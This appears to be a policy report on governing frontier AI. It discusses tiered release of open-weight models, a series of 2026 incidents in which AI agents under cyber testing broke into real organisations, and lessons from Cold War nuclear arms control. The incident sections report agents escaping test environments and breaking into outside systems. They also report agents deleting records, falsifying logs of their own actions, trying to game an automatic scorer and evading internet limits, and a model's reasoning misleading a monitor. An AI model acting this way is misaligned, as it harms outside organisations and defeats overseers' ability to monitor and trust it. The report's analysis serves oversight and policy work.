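AI Frontiers also objects to using closed developers' customs as the legal standard. If a court defined reasonable care as vetting users, monitoring them and withdrawing faulty models, every open-weight developer would be negligent by definition. Exempting cheap or small models would not solve this, because an open developer would lose the exemption as soon as its models became competitive. This is a serious problem for the due-care standard that Varian's model supports. A fair standard would specify how much risk a release may create and let each developer choose how to stay within that limit.

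### Which benefits survive above a dangerous threshold

Some of these benefits weaken when a model can do serious harm. Outside researchers can still find faults in it, but the developer cannot repair copies it does not control. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited K3 and found that the model very often recognised when it was being evaluated, and that measures of misalignment varied several-fold with the test set-up. These findings would have been more useful before the release, when Moonshot could still have acted on them. Independent researchers need access to a dangerous model, but they can have it without the public being able to download the model.

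Giving a model to selected defenders before attackers get it helps defence more than releasing it to everyone at once. But a small hospital outside the selected group gets no head start, and an open model may be the first good defensive tool it can afford. Open release therefore helps the defenders whom closed developers exclude, provided they can repair their systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

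Privacy and local adaptation are valuable at any level of capability, but people can get much of both from less dangerous models. The number of Qwen variants shows demand for open models in general, not a need for the most dangerous ones. Being free to adapt a model also lets users remove its safeguards.

The argument about concentrated power, by contrast, becomes stronger as models become more capable, because a model that is too dangerous to release gives a great deal of power to the company that keeps it. Open weights are only a partial remedy, though. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy would need more than a terabyte of memory, and few people could run it without renting computers from a large company.

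Restrictions still need good evidence, but a restriction on cyber-capable models is easier to justify now than it was in 2025. In August of that year, AI Frontiers could claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Several models have since completed the TLO simulation, although this does not prove widespread harm. The evidence on biological weapons remains much thinner.

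### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a series of access tiers to replace the choice between open and closed models. Most models would remain open. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. If no tier was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

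Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with experts in fields such as biology, but they do not set any thresholds themselves. They also hope that technical advances will move more models into the open tier. Researchers are trying to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models and to make safeguards harder to remove. Özcan and colleagues concede that these methods are immature, and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further.

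The approved-download tier looks like the weakest part of the proposal. If 1,000 researchers held copies and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 per cent, and a leak has the same effect as an open release. A sandbox avoids this because the weights stay in one place, but the developer would control who may study the model unless a public body ran the sandbox.

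Tiered release needs the cooperation of developers that have so far promised little. Moonshot signed neither the White House Accord nor the Paris call. Under tiered release, it would have to test versions of its models trained for misuse, show the results to outsiders, and accept that its best model might not qualify for open release. That is a lot to ask of a company that is behind, because free downloads help it win users from the leaders. Özcan and colleagues mention other commercial motives, such as lowering the price of a rival's product and creating demand for a developer's other services.

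Governments could require measures that developers will not take voluntarily, but their compute thresholds may miss the relevant models. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, the January 2026 predecessor to K3. That is below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about one-seventeenth of the reference point in China's TC260 framework. Moonshot may have used more to train K3.

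A smaller request would be for developers to host each new model for a fixed period before posting its weights. Moonshot hosted K3 for 11 days first, which gave the two agencies time for a limited set of tests without Moonshot having to sign anything. A longer period would allow fuller testing and give defenders a warning. AI Frontiers also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision, so these minimum requirements have support on both sides of the argument. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release when the results are bad.

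## The agent incidents and pauses of 2026

The developer of a closed model can switch it off, but must first notice that something is wrong. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of several real organisations, and some developers took months to find out. Most of these agents were undergoing tests of their hacking skills. Developers turn off some safeguards during such tests to measure a model's full abilities, and rely on the test environment to contain it.

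### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

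Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and, according to Dubach, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. A day later the two companies discovered they were tracing the same stolen credentials, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

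OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an evaluation, but the staff on call let it continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they shut it down and added protections. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before agents entered Hugging Face. The leaders in charge of detecting incidents still didn't understand how much the agents were communicating with one another.

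OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It could have acted on them without a doctrine shared with other companies. Several groups inside OpenAI each knew part of what was happening, but the company apparently had no rule that a single alarm was enough to stop the tests. OpenAI later adopted a rule that staff pause unless they can quickly show an alarm to be false. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June.

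### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

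In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, and it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

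All four happened in test environments built by Irregular, a contractor based in Tel Aviv. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's disclosure eight days earlier had therefore led, through a competitor and Irregular, to the discovery of another OpenAI incident.

Meta and Google had the same problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had compromised an outside organisation during a test by Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. It did so only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

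This was a common-cause failure, because the four developers had separate safety policies but all depended on one contractor, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. In one test, Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several customers attacked that site, so one outside organisation suffered from the mistakes of several developers at once.

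Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, which made them hard to spot. But it runs thousands of simulations before each release. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a developer with 5,000 runs would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident, and four such developers would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one between them.

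Irregular attributed the disclosures to a single underlying issue in one test scenario and said they were not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic described three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that incidents with the same root cause are still separate. He added that Irregular's account contained nothing an outsider could check. Irregular also said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google had not done so when Irregular published its post.

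Relying on one contractor also had an advantage. Once Anthropic found the fault, Irregular could warn every affected developer, and did so by the end of July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). With four separate contractors, fewer developers might have had the fault, but those that did might have taken longer to find it.

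Irregular's mistake does not explain every incident. EDRM (2026), a legal-technology group, warns against confusing an escape from a test environment with misbehaviour by an agent allowed to use the internet. OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment before they reached Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access before its own incident in July.

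The cases still had some similarities. The testers had all switched off safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor the British institute gave agents clear instructions about what they could do on the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) raises the possibility that the leading developers had crossed a shared capability threshold. Models that reach a similar level of skill at about the same time could cause similar accidents whatever their developers' rules.

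### How long victims and the public waited

On 18 June, an agent also accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September. The intervals below run from the first access, with a range where only the month is known.

| Incident | Access | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July by Hugging Face (5 days), 21 July by OpenAI (10 days) |
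| Anthropic, earliest incidents disclosed in July | April | 27 July (88–117 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | By 9 September (at most 251 days) | 9 September (221–251 days) |
| Google's Gemini | May | No date given | 18 September (110–140 days) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September (84 days) | No firm date |

These intervals include both the time a developer took to notice an incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic overlooked its earliest cases for about three months but notified the victims within three days of finding them. Google had known since late July but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. The 84 days in the Medicare case could reflect a delay in noticing the incident or in reporting it.

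A common reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would have made little difference to Anthropic's victims, because nearly all of their wait came before Anthropic knew. A common minimum standard for how developers monitor tests could have shortened that wait. Anthropic thinks it would have found the problem sooner by watching the logs in real time.

Google thought it did not need to announce its incidents because Gemini had stopped by itself and the safety checks had worked as intended. It told the three companies, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, and notified authorities. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it identified its target as real, but Anthropic published that case. The two developers had similar incidents at the same contractor but made opposite decisions about publishing them. A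 shared definition of a reportable incident might have prevented the inconsistency.

Anthropic's later work also weakens Google's reason for silence. When Anthropic re-ran its research model from points in the original test, the model usually continued the attack. It may therefore have stopped by chance in the original test, and stopping once does not show that a model's safeguards are reliable.

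### What outside evaluators added

The incident at AISI, the British institute, shows how quickly a tester can act when it is monitoring an evaluation. AISI ran seven models through 122 simulated attacks. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions but no resulting harm. It then took six days to tell OpenAI, two of whose agents' actions were among the 19, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

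One of those two actions shows how failures could spread between developers. An OpenAI agent reused an access credential that a competing company's agent had left in public. Nothing serious followed, but the other agent's carelessness had helped OpenAI's agent exceed its limits.

The closest outside examination was of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

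METR also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The disagreement affects the remedy, because hiding the answers might stop agents trying to steal them, but agents trying to deceive a scorer might also try to deceive its replacement.

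METR found that the agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records it examined contained small successful falsifications. Developers search such records for past incidents, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that none occurred.

OpenAI controlled much of this investigation. It set the period under review, excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the scope, and could remove non-public information. METR said the removals did not affect its important conclusions, except where its report noted them. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that, while editing, it had considered the risk that the report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders.

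Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR, including eight weeks of work, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without common terms of access, each developer decides how much scrutiny to accept after its own accident. Because METR is examining both companies, it could miss the same problems in both investigations.

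Even so, the record would have been poorer if developers had investigated only themselves. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that its models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, after it began preparing records for METR, it withdrew the claim about what the models believed and reported recklessness and biased reasoning. A safeguard that depends on a model's own explanation can repeat the model's mistake. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

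### The pauses

The incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some, but not all, of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls this a temporary halt in AI training, which makes the pause sound broader than it was.

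OpenAI stopped more work in September, including training of its latest models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the training pause to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to incidents over the summer. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned.

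| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July | Agents took over an internal service | Cyber evaluations | About two days |
| OpenAI, 20–25 July | Hugging Face breach | The evaluation involved, then all work on the main model behind the attack | No fixed end; restarts decided case by case |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Incidents found in its test records | Cyber evaluations, then riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
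| OpenAI, August | Safety review after Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning before release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Not stated |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | An agent evaded internet limits on 20 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
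| OpenAI, late September | A model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |

OpenAI's first pause shows the risk of restarting too early. The company repaired the weakness it knew about, but agents found another within days. The restart needed to depend on a condition, such as an outside test of whether the new controls worked, because a pause of fixed length would not have solved this problem.

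There is little evidence that competitors slowed down in response. Meta's chief executive implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google had presumably done most of the training before OpenAI's September pause, so the announcement is weak evidence of its later pace.

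In July, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find a problem of its own, so Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations two days after the disclosure. This supports the case for separate actors that learn from one another. But a disclosure leads other developers to stop in this way only if they search their records and find something, so a rival that never looks can continue at full speed.

Pausing evaluations can also temporarily reduce safety, because developers use them to learn what a model can do before releasing it. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a better way to contain them. This protects outsiders, but Irregular says some tests need the internet to resemble real attacks. If developers keep training while the tests are less realistic, they may know less about their next models.

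### What self-reported cases leave out

Almost all of the evidence comes from organisations that looked for incidents and chose to publish them. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have searched. Even a thorough search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search missed the January case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much larger search that followed, which found no other case as serious.

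The incidents also became public close together partly because one disclosure prompted other searches, so their timing does not show that agents suddenly became more dangerous in July. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Reports from Meta and Google raised the number of developers to four, but all four had used the same contractor, Irregular, so their cases are closer to one observation about that contractor than to four about developers.

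The cases also cannot show that a common doctrine would have done better, since every developer involved set its own rules and no comparable group followed a shared one. The known break-ins were precursors of systemic risk. None impaired a whole sector, and most of the damage stayed with a few organisations.

### The coordination gap and a registry of plans

Mengesha argues that developers' frameworks concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what organisations should do together once prevention fails, which he calls the coordination gap. Each company's framework has internal triggers, but other companies do not know how that company would respond when one is met. In an emergency, they may have to discuss important questions with each other for the first time.

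He attributes the gap to incentives. A company that prepares for a shared emergency pays the cost itself, while everyone benefits. Companies also prefer vague commitments because these leave them free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

Under his proposed registry, an independent panel with changing members would write a set of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies then file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority compares the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and suggests changes. Exercises and real incidents lead to new scenarios. The authority can keep sensitive plans confidential, and companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing resources.

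The Hugging Face breach gives a rough idea of how much the registry could have helped. If it had covered attacks by AI agents of unknown origin, and every developer had promised to check its logs within a day of a report of one, OpenAI might have identified its agents on 17 July instead of 20 July. This would have helped Hugging Face little, because it had already shut the agents out. But agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and an earlier search might have stopped them. The registry would have helped Anthropic's victims much less, because nobody can carry out a response plan before noticing the incident.

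Mengesha accepts the objection that nobody could force companies to follow their plans, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, especially if institutions need practice. He also concedes that geopolitical rivals are unlikely to join a global registry soon, so he would start with national registries, bilateral agreements or groups of laboratories, and make their procedures compatible so they could connect later.

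Triggers can also be badly set. If they cause too many false alarms, companies will stop taking them seriously, and if they are too high, harm will build up unnoticed. Mengesha adds that the scenarios might omit the emergency that happens, that companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios for their own benefit, and that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out. OpenAI's experience makes this last worry credible. On 27 June its monitoring tool worked and its staff responded, but they let the evaluation continue. Regular exercises would test such decisions better than a written plan.

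The registry might also make responses too similar. If the authority persuaded every developer to adopt the same procedure, a flaw in it could disable all their responses at once. Mengesha prefers compatible procedures to uniform ones, which reduces this danger but does not address shared suppliers. The plans he proposes would list triggers, actions and resources. If such plans had been in place and had also listed contractors, the authority could have seen before the incidents that four competing developers all relied on Irregular.

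## Evidence from nuclear weapons

For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other. They never agreed on a doctrine for preventing nuclear war, but they agreed on practical rules about emergency messages, ships, nuclear tests and missiles. Their record helps show which parts of a doctrine rivals need to share.

### How far the two doctrines differed

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would suffer unbearable retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by striking first. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union rejected this idea. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* cited Soviet military manuals that stressed fighting and winning a nuclear war. According to *The Window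 of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B, a panel formed in 1976 to reassess American intelligence, promoted the view that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike.

Former Soviet officials later gave a different picture. Hines (1995) interviewed many of them for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a related study, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. A 1968 Soviet defence ministry analysis found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At a 1972 exercise, officers told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to push a button.

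American and Soviet planners still disagreed about limited nuclear war. In the late 1970s and the 1980s the Pentagon adopted plans for limited nuclear strikes, which it hoped would keep a war from escalating, while Soviet officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, thought this disagreement strengthened deterrence, because Soviet leaders would expect even a small American strike to end in all-out war.

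It was more dangerous that both sides had considered pre-emption, which means striking first on evidence that the enemy is about to attack. American war plans consistently included it, and Soviet leaders kept it as an option until 1980. If both sides plan this way, one side's defensive preparations can set off the other's attack. Rivals can therefore be less safe because they would respond to much the same trigger in the same way.

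Stated doctrine was also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken discusses historical work that found a gap between the theory of mutual assured destruction and what American policymakers did. Hines found that Soviet missile manufacturers had more influence than the General Staff over how many weapons the country built. He concluded that American misreadings of Soviet intentions had little effect on the arms race but could have misled leaders in an extreme crisis. He relied largely on memories, and former officers had reasons to present themselves as cautious. The findings about industry did not entirely persuade the Pentagon official who sponsored the related study.

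### Agreements on conduct

In the mid-1950s the American and Soviet governments disagreed about which danger mattered most. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes Americans who feared a "nuclear Pearl Harbor" and Soviet officials who feared another invasion from Germany, this time with battlefield nuclear weapons. Arms control talks made little progress.

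The United States and the Soviet Union had trouble communicating during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*. In June 1963 they reached the first practical agreement, to set up a direct emergency link known as the hotline. President Kennedy (1963) called it a way to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to a commentary published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

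An actor can use a hotline only if it knows whom to call. Hugging Face could not have used one in July 2026 because it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further and regulated behaviour. Before it was signed, Soviet warships had collided with an American destroyer, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber had crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement required ships to keep a safe distance and banned simulated attacks. Each navy also had to warn of dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead, report incidents through naval attachés and attend an annual review. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

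Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. Generally better relations may explain some of this fall, since the two countries signed the agreement at the same summit as two major arms treaties. Bogart notes in *Incidents at Sea* that a history of the subject lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including some with China. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 in under eight years, so either the two counts use different definitions or incidents later became much rarer.

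Behaviour in tense periods is better evidence that the agreement worked. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated harassment of one of its ships and considered postponing the annual review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the Americans went to Moscow (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). In 1983 the Soviet navy interfered with the search for a Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down, but stopped after the United States protested under the agreement (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

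The reviews were private. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish the pilot. AI developers might also admit more to one another in a private review than in a public report, though anyone whose systems an AI agent had entered would still need to know.

Pedrozo argued against a similar agreement with China. The American and Soviet navies both wanted free access to the oceans, but the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. In addition, most Chinese harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which an agreement between navies would not bind. Both objections apply to AI, because rules of conduct need some agreement about which conduct is legitimate, and a pact between frontier developers would not bind contractors or developers that never signed it.

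### Tests, weapons and what each side could see

Treaties on nuclear tests and weapons reflected what each side could observe. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections.

| Agreement | What the parties accepted | How they could check |
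|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No tests except underground | Instruments that detect distant explosions |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Rules for ships and aircraft | Crews saw violations themselves |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Elimination of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections |

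None of these agreements required a shared theory of deterrence. They set common minimum standards on particular points, and each side could be more cautious if it wished. But they lasted only as long as the parties wanted them. The 1987 treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew.

### The attempt at a single authority

The most ambitious proposal came before any of these agreements. In March 1946, experts advising the US State Department proposed that an international authority own the world's raw materials for atomic energy and run all the dangerous facilities, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority's plants would be spread across several countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the authority collapsed.

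*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the UN negotiations that followed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version in June. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, demanded swift punishment of violators and began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could keep making bombs through most of the transition. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament instead. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, the veto would stay and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December the Baruch Plan received ten votes in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

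Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Whichever country disclosed or disarmed first would have been worse off if the plan then collapsed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly, which ended in August 1949, to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan.

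This history shows how hard it is to create a central authority once one party is ahead. Because the authority was never set up, we cannot tell whether it would have made everyone safer or spread its own mistakes to everyone. A leading AI developer would face the same problem over which steps should come first, and an inspector who saw enough to reassure its rivals might also learn its most valuable methods. An evaluator could reduce that second risk by reporting only whether the developer had kept to an agreed limit, if rivals trusted the evaluator.

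### The partial regime that followed

*You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* notes that the UN commission that had debated the plan was dissolved in 1952 and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave the agency a larger role. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. Every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

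Under nuclear safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb, so inspectors know what size of discrepancy matters. The method is weaker against material and sites that a country never declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA later sought wider powers of inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

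The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains much of a shared doctrine, since it identifies the danger, the forbidden act and the body that verifies compliance. But it doesn't set the same minimum standard for every member, because its main prohibition exempts five of them. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it. Cohere's chief executive made a similar complaint about AI when he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel.

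Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. In March 1963, when four countries had tested them, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without an acknowledged test. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

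The treaty probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much. Kennedy was warning of a possibility, not making a forecast. Many countries also held back because an ally protected them, weapons were expensive or the superpowers pressured them.

### Three near-misses

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. The error was technical, but Soviet doctrine made it more dangerous. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet defence leaders had put more emphasis on launching their missiles on warning of an attack, which leaves little time to discover a mistake. A doctrine shared with the Americans would not have prevented the false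 alarm, but an agreement by both sides to wait longer before launching could have made it less dangerous.

Six weeks later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret 1990 American review, which found that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* cites a similar warning by an American general, Leonard Perroots. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The main cause of the danger was what each side believed about the other's plans, since Soviet leaders feared that an exercise could hide a real attack.

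Poor communication caused the third alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. Some analysts doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered a launch. OpenAI had a similar internal failure in 2026, when separate teams each knew part of what its agents were doing.

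### Whether more nuclear states are safer

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely. He thought even a weak country could deter attackers with a few weapons that could survive an attack, and that its leaders would be cautious because they could see what a war would do.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that leaders do not fully control the organisations that hold the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it becomes stronger, new nuclear states may leave their weapons exposed, and complicated safety systems fail in ways nobody planned for. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he documented accidents and false warnings involving American nuclear weapons.

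History supports parts of both arguments. Brezhnev's fear at the 1972 exercise is what Waltz would expect. The Soviet missile industry, which built more weapons than the armed forces requested, fits Sagan's account better. So does Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, although no president ordered an attack. Waltz and Sagan were also concerned with different risks. Another nuclear state might deter deliberate attacks on itself but also add a place where an accident could start.

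Waltz's argument gives little support to having many AI developers. Deterrence works only if attackers fear retaliation, but a criminal with a downloaded model may expect never to be identified, and an AI agent that escapes from a test may not fear retaliation. Sagan's argument applies more directly, because AI developers also run complicated safety systems that staff can misread or overrule.

### The possibility of luck

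The absence of nuclear war does not prove that any of these arrangements worked. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that, despite many confident theories, nobody really knows why a thermonuclear war has never happened. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. Survival so far is compatible with a 1 per cent annual risk, which would mean a 63 per cent chance of war over the next century.

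The near-misses can support either optimism or pessimism, since the safeguards held each time but Petrov might have been off duty. The naval evidence is stronger, because collisions and mock attacks were common enough to count before and after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. AI developers could likewise learn whether a common rule makes their agents escape less often long before they could learn whether it prevents a catastrophe.

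### What carries over to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected several problems of nuclear verification to recur with AI. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, outwit well-resourced cheats and track equipment with both civilian and military uses across whole countries. The paper said governments were less willing to pay for such checks on AI because they gave AI security a low priority, but expected this to change if the risks became more pressing. The incidents of 2026 and the agreement between the United States and China to hold a dialogue on AI suggest that this change has begun.

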